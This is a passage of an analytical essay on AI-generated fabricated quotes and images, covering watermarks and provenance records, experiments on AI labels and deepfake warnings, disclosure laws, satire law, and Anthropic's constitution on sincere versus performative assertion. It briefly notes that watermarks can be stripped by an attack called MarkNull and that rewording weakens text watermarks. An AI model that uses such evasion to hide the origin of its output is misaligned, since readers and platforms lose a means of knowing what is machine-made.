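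An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. One changes pixel values across the whole image by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the other detects the resulting pattern. Developers train such systems on cropped, compressed or recoloured copies so that the second network can still find the pattern after these edits. A screenshot usually keeps enough of the pixels for the network to detect the pattern.

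Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI now adds a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark to its images, and that in 2026 Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital. But a detector recognises only the watermarks of generators that take part, and people can run some image models on their own computers, outside any company's control. Watermarks can also be removed. Researchers showed at a security conference in August 2026 that an attack called MarkNull can strip them from AI-generated images. If the detector finds nothing, the picture may be a real photograph, an image from a generator that doesn't take part, or an image whose watermark someone has removed.

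Even a perfect provenance record covers only how the file was made. If a campaigner hired an actor to play Martin and photographed him with a C2PA-compatible camera, the manifest would correctly show an unedited photograph, but the caption would still be false.

### Why a copied quote has no record

Labels and provenance records work least well for text. When a user copies Martin's two sentences from a chatbot into a leaflet, normally only the words move. A manifest needs a file to hold it, and the leaflet is a new file made by the user's own software. If the user pastes the quote onto a picture of a terraced house, the new picture can have its own valid record that doesn't mention the chatbot.

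Developers can also watermark the words themselves. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from a list of likely candidates. A watermarking scheme uses a secret key to favour some candidates slightly, and a detector with the same key counts how often the favoured ones appear. The pattern survives copying because it is in the words, but the detector needs a lot of text to find it.

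Suppose that in a simplified watermarking scheme, a key favours half of all words at each step, and the model picks favoured words 70% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. A 200-word passage would then contain about 140 favoured words, which would happen in fewer than one in ten million ordinary passages of that length. Martin's quote has only 14 words, of which about ten would be favoured, and 9% of ordinary 14-word quotes would contain at least that many by chance. A detector strict enough to avoid wrongly flagging honest writers' work would therefore miss Martin's quote. Rewording the quote would weaken the pattern further.

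### Describing the process or warning of deception

If a record survives, or if the person posting admits to using AI, a platform can add a visible label. The label can describe how the item was made ("AI-generated") or warn that it may deceive. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans in October and December 2023. Each participant saw one social-media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share it, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

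In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label. If belief follows a bell curve, a person in the middle of the labelled group would rank about 44th from the bottom among 100 people who saw no label, instead of 50th. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations and "False" by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. The second experiment combined a description of how the image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". "AI-generated" plus the warning had the largest effect, 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the middle person at about 37th.

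The label "AI-generated" by itself had no detectable effect on people's willingness to share the post in either experiment, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" both reduced it. Some participants apparently believed a picture less but were still as willing to share it. They may have cared about its gist, or found it funny or striking.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan repeated part of this work in Germany in April 2025 and found no difference between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading". Their 877 participants judged whether the events shown in twelve Instagram-style posts had happened. Half of the posts used real news photographs. "AI-generated" lowered belief that the events had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.28. However, the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the comparison was less clean than the American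 one.

Other experiments found that AI labels had smaller or odd effects. In two experiments on political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels changed how much people thought a human had contributed to an image, but not whether they thought it was true. *From AI labels to trust* reports that labelled AI videos seemed less authentic, but the label had no direct effect on trust or willingness to share. The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated posts about health and food safety. An AI label made accurate posts less credible and often made false ones more credible. The reason is unclear, and with only eight posts, the result may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

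A warning about deception also requires knowledge that a process label doesn't. Software can sometimes detect that a picture of Martin came from an image generator. But somebody has to know that no such landlord exists and that the post presents him as real before calling the picture misleading, because the same picture on the cover of a novel needs no warning.

### True posts and posts without a label

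Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested the effect of labelling true items in two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, half the headlines were true and half were false, and each had one version written by a journalist and another by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered people's ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average. It lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount, and it also lowered ratings of headlines written by humans. The label "False" lowered ratings of false headlines by 9.33 points, more than three times as much.

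The second experiment varied the definition of "AI-generated" to find out why. Some participants first learned that it meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only polished the style. Others learned that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. The label had no detectable effect in either group. It lowered ratings only when participants had no definition or learned that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. People who see an unexplained label seem to assume the most extreme use of AI.

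*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a similar problem with images. In two experiments with 11,044 people, labels on AI-generated images made participants less inclined to believe and share political news posts, even when the posts were true. If a chatbot tidied a landlord's honest words, they could therefore get the same label as Martin's invented ones and lose about as much credibility.

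Labels may also affect unlabelled posts. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that when fact-checkers labelled some false headlines, people became more likely to believe the unlabelled ones, presumably because they assumed someone had checked them. This is called the *implied truth effect*. In the first experiment, belief in unlabelled headlines rose by about a third as much as belief in labelled ones fell.

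AI labels seem to have a weaker effect of this kind. In the German experiment, the researchers labelled only three of the six AI-generated images each participant saw. These participants found the unlabelled images slightly more authentic than people who saw no labels did. The gain was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth of the drop for labelled images. It was clearer for real photographs than for unlabelled fakes, where the estimate was 0.011 and could have been due to chance. If only the real photographs gained, the effect would be harmless or even useful, but Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to tell.

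Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, although the margin of error in their second experiment does not rule out one as large as the German estimate. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, however, found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which surveyed over 1,300 people, found that labelling AI images made false claims illustrated with human-made pictures more believable. A false claim illustrated with a picture of the actor playing Martin would become more believable in the same way.

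### Viewers who knew the video was fake

Even when a label convinces a viewer that an item such as the landlord quote is fake, the item may still influence her. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with videos they had made themselves, so that no participant could have seen them before. In their first two experiments, an invented local official called John Carter seems to admit on hidden camera that he took a bribe. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", and others read only that deepfakes exist.

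The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning about this video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real footage of an actor | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | – | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real footage of an actor | 83.3% | – | 78.9% |

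Another group in the bribe experiment saw a version of the video where background noise drowned out the confession, and only 10.4% of them judged Carter guilty because of the video. On a scale from −3 to 3, average belief in his guilt was −0.29 in that group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 among people who saw it with the specific warning. The specific warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect.

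The video still influenced many people who believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still used what Carter says in it to conclude that he was guilty.

The general warning made people less certain of Carter's guilt, even when the footage was real, although it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such warnings because they may spread distrust of all video. The specific warning also persuaded many viewers of the real footage that it was fake, so a mistaken label could discredit a genuine recording of a landlord.

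An important weakness of these experiments is that Carter exists only in the researchers' story, so participants may have treated the video as a clue to how the story goes, much as a film audience accepts that a character committed the crime on screen. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations of this kind. Most groups in the second and third experiments were also small, with 34 to 60 people each.

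Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, addressed the second problem but not the first. They ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about an invented hit-and-run crash and then saw a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but warned participants still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video.

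The second of these experiments also introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the bad reputation removed only about half of the effect the video had with no warning and a good reputation. One explanation Spearing and colleagues consider is that people dislike gaps in a story. If the witness is fake, nobody knows who was driving, and the politician is the only suspect.

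On this account, Martin's quote should lose more of its influence than the accusation did, because a reader who learns that Martin is invented has no crime to explain. But a confession and an accusation are both about what one man did, while Martin's quote is about landlords in general.

### Correcting one claim and leaving the other

An "AI-generated" label under Martin's quote suggests that no real landlord said it but doesn't establish this, since a chatbot could have tidied up a real landlord's words. The label "No landlord said this" would fully correct that particular claim but, like a chatbot's note to its own user, would not address the general claim about landlords.

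Research on persuasive text shows that readers can believe an AI label and still be persuaded by the text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, participants read AI-written messages about policies. Of those who saw an AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages shifted support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no significant difference to that shift. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made an article about a policy proposal seem less accurate but did not change support for the proposal.

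This doesn't mean that the labels failed, because a good argument for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it. Learning that AI wrote it gives a reader no reason to reject it. Martin's quote contains no argument, only what looks like testimony, and a label that mentions only AI may not make the reader see the difference.

An experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam comes closest to measuring both claims. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the team showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a real political speech or a manipulated one. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extreme speech against immigrants.

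Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the real speeches, yet their opinion of both politicians fell. A fact-check made viewers believe even less that the events took place, but it did not improve their view of what the politicians are like. Most of the damage to the politicians' reputations faded within a week. But Pelosi and Buma are individuals whom participants already knew, and no published experiment seems to have measured both judgements for an invented member of a group.

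Such an experiment could use the landlord quote and randomly assign participants to six groups. The first group would read nothing about landlords, and the second would read the quote with no label. The third would read it labelled "AI-generated", the fourth would read it with the words "We made this quote up. No landlord said it", and the fifth would read it with those words and a survey figure. The sixth would read an equally contemptuous quote from a real landlord, with its source.

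After an unrelated task, participants who had seen a quote would say whether they thought a real landlord had said it. All six groups would estimate how many landlords in 100 see tenants as just a source of income, and would do so again a week later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the average estimate is 30 among people who read nothing, 38 among those who saw the unlabelled quote, and 36 among those who saw the AI label, and that the label cuts the share who think Martin is real from 70% to 20%. The label would then have corrected most of the false belief that Martin is real, but removed only 2 of the 8 points that the quote had added to the estimate about landlords in general.

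The sixth group matters because genuine quotes probably raise estimates too. If the real landlord's quote also raises them by 8 points, vivid examples mislead people about numbers whether or not they are invented, and the remedy would be to give people the survey figure. A second version with an invented tenant who boasts of wrecking flats would show whether the results depend on which side the audience favours.

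The experiment would have to be large because people's guesses about percentages vary widely. If their standard deviation is 25 points, the researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group, or nearly 15,000 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. That is more people than in any of the label experiments described here.

### How often the labels appear

Researchers running experiments know which items are fake and can make sure they are labelled, but platforms label much less reliably. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms with its C2PA provenance record attached. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign of where the video came from, and it put the notice in the description. That month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported that large platforms had labelled less than a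 third of more than 500 AI-generated test posts.

On 27 May 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, YouTube introduced more prominent labels and began adding them automatically to synthetic videos it detects that uploaders have not declared. For adverts, Meta relies on advertisers' reports and provenance data in the file, and it distinguishes realistic AI-generated people from minor edits. Wu and colleagues call for independent tests of how many items such rules reach in practice.

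In the German experiment, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of an AI-generated image by about 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, while unlabelled images gained 0.019. As a rough estimate, if both figures held on real platforms, labels would reduce overall belief in fakes only if platforms labelled more than about 17% of them. With 30% labelled, average belief would fall by about 0.014, less than a sixth of the effect on a single labelled image. The true break-even point is probably lower, since unlabelled fakes may gain less than 0.019 and people may expect labels less when they are rarer.

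A label can also fail to prevent a false impression. Public Citizen's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections* calls the AI mark on the Republican video of James Talarico "all but invisible". The label on the Philippine schoolboy video did not stop other accounts from passing it off as real.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image. Participants remembered the picture's origin poorly, many thought the real photograph was AI-generated, and labels did little to correct these mistakes. Those who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

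### What the law requires

The European Union, China and California now require some form of disclosure.

| Law | Main duties | Text | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers mark output so that software can detect it; organisations and professionals disclose deepfakes | Covered, with an exception for text under editorial control | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
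| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms add visible labels and hidden data | Covered | 1 September 2025 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers embed hidden data and offer users a visible label and a free detection tool | Not covered | 2 August 2026; large platforms from 1 January 2027 |

The later EU date comes from the Act's 2026 amendment. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling in June 2026 and guidelines in July. Pawelczyk and colleagues give the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. California's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but in October 2025 the state postponed it and added the duties for platforms.

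China's measures go furthest. They cover text, pictures, sound and video, and they penalise people who remove labels or who label human-made content as AI-generated. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden data and label what they find. But a label doesn't excuse a false claim. Chinese authorities detained someone for six days over an invented video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post had an AI label.

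The European rules fit illustrative fabrications less well. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, sound or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake recording of a real chief executive clearly qualifies. Martin does not exist, so a lawyer could argue from the wording alone that a video of him qualifies only if it shows a real place or event. The Act also allows for satire and fiction, and it does not require people who use AI for purely personal purposes to disclose it.

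The Act requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to disclose this if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A housing charity whose editor knowingly approved Martin's quote could therefore publish its leaflet without mentioning AI. The chatbot's developer would still have to mark the text for software to detect, but no detector could reliably find the mark in 14 words.

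## Satire and parody

Satire is supposed to make clear without a label that it is invented, and it can be far crueller than Martin's quote without deceiving anyone. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's calm, public-spirited narrator suggests that poor Irish families sell their babies as food. He thinks the dish would suit landlords, who have "already devoured most of the parents". Readers can understand Swift's criticism of landlords without believing that any of them ate their tenants.

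Satire of this kind passes a *recognition test*. Its maker intends the audience to recognise that the words or events are invented, and it still makes its point when they do. The test also applies to parody, which imitates a particular person or style. Martin's quote in a leaflet fails the test because it works as testimony only if the reader thinks a landlord said it.

Amy Kremer's flood picture fails the first half of the test because nothing in it invited viewers to see that the girl was invented. Kremer could reply that it passes because she thought its message survived exposure, but people who defend a fake after its exposure are relying on the second half alone. Swift's readers are left with a comparison they can judge for themselves, between eating people and taking everything they live on, whereas the flood picture leaves viewers with a fact about the storm that they knew from the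 news.

### Four versions of the landlord joke

An obvious caricature passes easily. A model could write: "The mould has lived here longer than the tenant and never complained, so it gets the bigger bedroom." – Lord Damp of Mildew, owner of eleven flats and one bucket. (This quote is invented, like Martin's.) The name and the bedroom show that the quote is invented, and its criticism of landlords who resent repairs doesn't depend on readers believing Lord Damp is real.

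A deadpan quote is a harder case. Martin's two sentences exaggerate so little that if they appeared on a satirical news site, only the setting would show that they were a joke. Regular readers would know that nobody had said them, but a reader who arrived through a link might not.

A realistic street interview with an invented landlord usually fails as satire, because people watch street interviews to find out what ordinary people say. Calling it satire in the caption doesn't help much. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an Instagram video of invented Iranians giving interviews after the supposed fall of their government. The description called the video satire and included the hashtag "#ai", but it opened with "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and viewers had to expand the text to see the hashtag. An interview could work as satire if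 the landlord said something impossible, such as that he was evicting a family to make room for their deposit.

When someone reposts satire without its source, readers can still recognize it if the clues are in the quote itself, as they are with Lord Damp. The only clue that Martin was satire was the site's name, so a copy without that name has the same effect as the leaflet.

### When people miss the joke

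In 2019 Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, reported how often Americans believed claims that began as satire. Every two weeks for six months, they chose ten of the most widely shared false political stories on social media and asked a representative group of more than 800 people about claims based on them. Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* reports that 23 of the 120 falsehoods came from the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site. For eight of those 23, at least 15% of Republicans called the claim "definitely true". One of the most widely believed was a series of invented quotes attributed to Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman.

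Nine more falsehoods came from The Onion, another satirical site, and these fooled Democrats more often. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

The participants apparently judged the claims without seeing the site's name or design. Some might have recognised the original article as a joke, and others had probably never seen it and found the claim plausible. The survey is therefore mainly useful as evidence of what happens when a satirical claim circulates without its source, which is the more common danger for a quote that someone copies from a chatbot. It provides little evidence of how people read the Babylon Bee itself.

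People can also see that something is comedy and still mistake its target. Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator on television to mock such commentators. Heather LaMarre and colleagues reported in 2009 that conservative viewers were more likely than liberal viewers to think he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Similarly, a landlord might read a quote written to mock people like Martin and agree with him.

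Garrett and Poulsen also ran an experiment, published in 2019, on how to warn people about false Facebook posts. They compared notices that fact-checkers disputed the post, that other users disputed it, or that its publisher described itself as a humour site. Only the humour label clearly worked. It made people less likely to believe and share the posts, and participants said they valued it. Garrett suspected that it worked because it explained why the claim was false, which a fact-checker's notice did not.

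This is a reason for a model writing satire to include the word "satire" in the item where the format allows. The result does not show that readers can trust the word whenever it appears, since anyone can call a hoax humour. Readers may also believe an invented story despite an honest label. Christopher Blair, a liberal writer in Maine, ran a Facebook page that mocked conservatives with invented stories and carried notices saying that nothing on it was real. The *Washington Post* reported in 2018 that many conservative readers believed the stories anyway.

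### How much AI political imagery is a joke

Many AI-generated political images are not meant to fool anyone. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, creators of political content. They sorted AI depictions of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the depiction flattered or attacked the candidate.

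| | Use of AI is obvious | Use of AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters the candidate | *Soft fake*: Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as a dancing rapper | *Auth fake*: a candidate's speech dubbed into another language with his approval |
| Attacks the candidate | *Deep roast*: two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | *Deepfake*: a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

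The interviewees had expected mostly hidden attacks but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made the AI obvious because they feared lawsuits and losing their reputations. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said this didn't reduce their influence much. His team had made a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was artificial, and he said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real".

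Shrivastav's picture passes the recognition test, but its message may still be false or unfair. A caricature can convince people of something false about its subject even when they know the scene is invented. These interviews also can't show how common each type was, and a creator who deceived people had good reason not to tell a researcher.

In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on images in 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote and flagged 5.9% as AI-generated. A vision-language model then sorted the flagged images by their apparent purpose. Of these, 49.4% were non-political or "benign", a category that covers political satire and symbolic images. The share that was satire is unknown, partly because the "defamatory" category also includes mockery. Realistic fabricated scenes were less common, but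 on X they drew more views than most other political categories.

In a test on posts from the same collection, the detector correctly identified 77.9% of AI images and 99.2% of real ones. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of AI images was about 6.6%, and roughly one in eight flagged images was real.

Stanusch and colleagues examined the top search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and more than 80% of the AI content on the two platforms was photorealistic. Most AI items under the hashtags for Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, were political satire, with leaders shown as toddlers or in absurd situations, and most of that satire was also photorealistic. A photorealistic image can still be obviously invented if everyone knows that what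 it shows is false, as with an image of Trump as a toddler.

Viewers can recognise jokes about Trump or Modi because they know a lot about both men. They know nothing about an invented landlord, so they can't notice that he is behaving out of character. The studies of famous politicians therefore probably overestimate how easily viewers would recognise satire in a clip about an ordinary member of a group.

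### What the law protects

The leading American case on parody also depended on whether anyone would believe the parody. In 1983 *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock drinks advert in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print said it was a parody and not to be taken seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have thought the advert described real events, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

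In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Jerry Falwell's award for emotional distress over a parody advert. It held that a public figure can't win damages for distress over such a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The advert contained no statement that readers could reasonably take as fact. The Court refused to make an exception for "outrageous" parody because jurors would have to judge outrageousness by their own tastes, and because political cartoonists have long tried to offend.

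In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video that was easier to mistake for a real campaign advert. An AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" over campaign-style images. Kohls had labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. In September, California's governor signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee later joined the case, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

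One of the laws, AB 2839, covered harmful election media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Almost anyone who received such media could sue, and satire was exempt only if it carried a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025. *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) gives his reasons.

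California argued that the law didn't cover satire, because satire doesn't claim to be an authentic record. This argument was close to the recognition test, but Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had earlier said that a voter might believe the Harris video. Mendez agreed that deepfakes could harm elections, but thought California could have used narrower measures, such as banning only lies about when and where to vote. He wrote that a compulsory notice "would kill the joke". The disclaimer also had to be so large that it would often fill the screen.

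Garrett and Poulsen's participants valued a humour label, so a notice may not always spoil the joke. But they were judging a warning on a social-media post, not one that covers a whole video, and the label might still have made them laugh less.

The injunction on AB 2839 protects only the named plaintiffs. Mendez also struck down the other law, AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) explains that he relied on Section 230, a federal law that stops states from treating platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. California has appealed that ruling. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, lists no step after the plaintiffs' answer of 11 March 2026.

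Another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii in January 2026, also in a case brought by the Babylon Bee, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). All these rulings limit what the government can punish, but they don't oblige an AI company to write satire for anyone. The laws also concerned elections, so they wouldn't have applied to Martin.

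The European Union's AI Act sets a lighter disclosure duty for satire. Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses a deepfake in an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work must still disclose the AI content, but in a way that doesn't hamper people's enjoyment of the work. A comedy programme could presumably do this in its opening titles instead of during a sketch.

The word "evidently" means that the satire clause covers only work people can recognize as satire. The Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic, so, a little oddly, the clause matters only for material that looks real by itself but belongs to a work that is plainly a joke. A clip cut from that work can stop being evidently satirical and no longer qualify for the lighter duty. The duty probably doesn't apply to someone who only reposts the clip, because that person hasn't used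 an AI system. Written quotes are not deepfakes under the Act, and its separate rule for text has no satire clause.

### Mocking a group and mocking a powerful person

In *Hustler v. Falwell*, Falwell was famous and had a large television audience, so he could answer the magazine publicly. He could also sue it, though he lost. A landlord who feels that Martin misrepresents him has no comparable audience. He generally couldn't sue in the United States either, because courts there rarely let a member of a large group claim that a statement about the whole group defamed him.

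Jokes that people recognise as jokes may also do some harm. In a small experiment published in 2008, Thomas Ford and colleagues found that men with hostile attitudes to women were willing to give less money to a women's organisation after reading sexist jokes than after reading neutral ones. Ford's explanation is that a joke makes already prejudiced people feel freer to show their prejudice. This doesn't depend on anyone believing that the events in the joke happened, so an openly absurd cartoon of a food-stamp recipient could affect some viewers this way even though it would pass the recognition test.

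A great deal of satire is about groups, and a model that agreed to mock only named individuals would refuse much of it. Swift, for example, mocked a class of people who held power over others. A model could allow jokes about powerful groups and refuse jokes about weak ones, but it would have to decide which groups are powerful, and people with different politics would often disagree about that. Landlords have power over tenants, yet some own only one flat and struggle to pay the mortgage.

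Later work by Ford and colleagues suggests that the harm depends on the group. In experiments published in 2014, disparaging jokes increased tolerance of discrimination against groups that society is divided about, such as Muslims and gay men, but not against groups that most people already feel free to dislike, such as racists. It isn't clear where landlords would fall. The finding supports extra care with jokes about people's race, religion or sexuality, where the joke relies on a stereotype that part of the audience already believes.

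The better policy is to allow satire of groups but require clearer signs in the item itself that it is invented when the speaker is an ordinary member of a group. Readers who know Falwell's reputation can tell that a caricature of him is exaggerated, but they have no such knowledge of an invented landlord. A model can also aim the joke at something members of the group do, such as landlords ignoring mould, without suggesting that they are all alike.

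### When the user says it is satire

A user whose request for Martin's quote has just failed might add, "It's for satire." He may well be telling the truth, but the model lacks his knowledge of his audience and plans. Satirists rarely want to explain a joke before making it, and requiring proof would mostly annoy honest people. It would hurt deadpan comedy most, because deadpan looks the least like comedy.

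But a dishonest user can easily make the statement too, and the audience never sees it. If the model supplies the same believable quote as before, nothing has changed for the person who later reads the leaflet.

The model can resolve most of this by believing the user and writing satire. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 people who say "it's for satire" mean it. Refusing them all would fail 950 people to stop 50, while writing Martin's quote for them all would give the 50 what they wanted. A quote like Lord Damp's would suit many of the 950 but be of little use to the other 50, since nobody could pass it off as an interview.

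Some honest satirists would still be disappointed, because they need a deadpan line. The model can help them by writing the whole piece, with a headline, a silly organisation and an escalating absurdity, so that the quote appears in context. A writer for an established satirical site has a stronger case for receiving the line alone, since the site supplies the context, though the model usually has to take her word for where she works. If a user keeps asking the model to remove the jokes and make the speaker sound more real, he is not asking for satire, even if he calls it that.

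### What a model can check

Some of the evidence is in the request, and the rest is in the model's own draft.

| What to check | Points to satire | Points to a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | Asks for exaggeration, mockery or a comic format | Asks for something "realistic" that shows what people "really think" |
| Later changes | Make it funnier or stranger | Remove the absurd parts or the word "satire" |
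| Speaker in the draft | Impossible, or a known comic type | An ordinary person with an age, a job and a town |
| Setting in the draft | A sketch or a mock article | A news microphone, a street interview or a press quote |
| Draft without its caption | A stranger would still see the joke | A stranger would take it as real |
| Draft after the reader learns it is invented | The joke or comparison still works | Only an unsupported claim about the group remains |

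The check without the caption is the most useful one for anything people will copy. A developer could run it by asking a second model, which hasn't seen the request, whether a reader of the draft would think the person existed. In a picture or video, the sign that it's invented should be in the scene or the spoken words, since a caption is easy to lose. For example, a scene of a landlord handing a patch of mould the keys to the main bedroom would still look invented in a cropped copy without sound.

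None of these signs is decisive alone. "Realistic" can describe the drawing style of an absurd scene, and a comic character can have an age and a home town. If the signs conflict, the AI system can ask the user where the piece will appear, or write a version that is clearly satire and offer to adjust the tone.

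## What AI developers' rules say and how their models behave

When a chatbot writes Martin's quote, the words might count as the model's own statement, the user's, or nobody's. Whose statement it is matters because AI developers hold a model to a stricter standard for what it tells its user than for what it helps the user tell other people.

### What counts as the model's own word

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two kinds of assertion. A *sincere assertion* is a genuine first-person claim that something is true. A *performative assertion* is one that both sides know does not directly express the speaker's own views. Only sincere assertions can break Claude's honesty rules, so Claude is not being dishonest when it writes a persuasive essay, a role-play or even a lie at a user's request.

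Martin's quote seems to be performative, because the user asked Claude to write a realistic quote and so knows that Claude made it up. But another user might type, "What do landlords really think of tenants? Give me a quote." She may expect a real quote. If Claude replies with Martin, 58, and his eleven flats, and doesn't say that he is invented, she will probably think he is real. That would break the honesty rules, which forbid creating false impressions, including through "misleading implicature", where a speaker suggests something without stating it.

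The general claim is harder to classify. A user who wants a quote "showing what landlords really think" is asking Claude to invent a speaker and to describe landlords accurately. The user knows that Martin is invented but may take the contempt in his quote as Claude's honest view of landlords. In that case, the particular claim about Martin would be performative, but the general claim about landlords would be sincere. If Claude had no evidence that landlords despise tenants, it would have misled the user.

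Askell and colleagues discuss a simpler case, in which a user asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without commenting on whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot. The user in the landlord example could likewise ask "Do most landlords think like this?", which would call for a sincere answer. But this user has already asked for the truth about landlords by using the word "really", while the tarot question can be answered within the practice of tarot. Claude could address both claims by saying, "I made this landlord up, and I don't know how many landlords would agree with him" (an invented example).

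### Helping a user deceive someone else

Claude's honesty towards the user does not protect people who read a leaflet containing invented quotes, because they never talk to Claude. Askell and colleagues write that the honesty rules "say nothing about" whether Claude should help with tasks that involve deception. That decision falls under the rules on avoiding harm. For example, Claude may compile a report on manipulation tactics but should not help someone manipulate another person into self-harm.

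The constitution's section on harm says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to produce deceptive artifacts, such as essays or summaries, or to help people who are trying to make them. That sentence has no exception for small deceptions, so Claude may have reason to refuse to write Martin's quote even for a leaflet that would do little damage. But the same passage tells Claude to weigh benefits and drawbacks and make a judgement.

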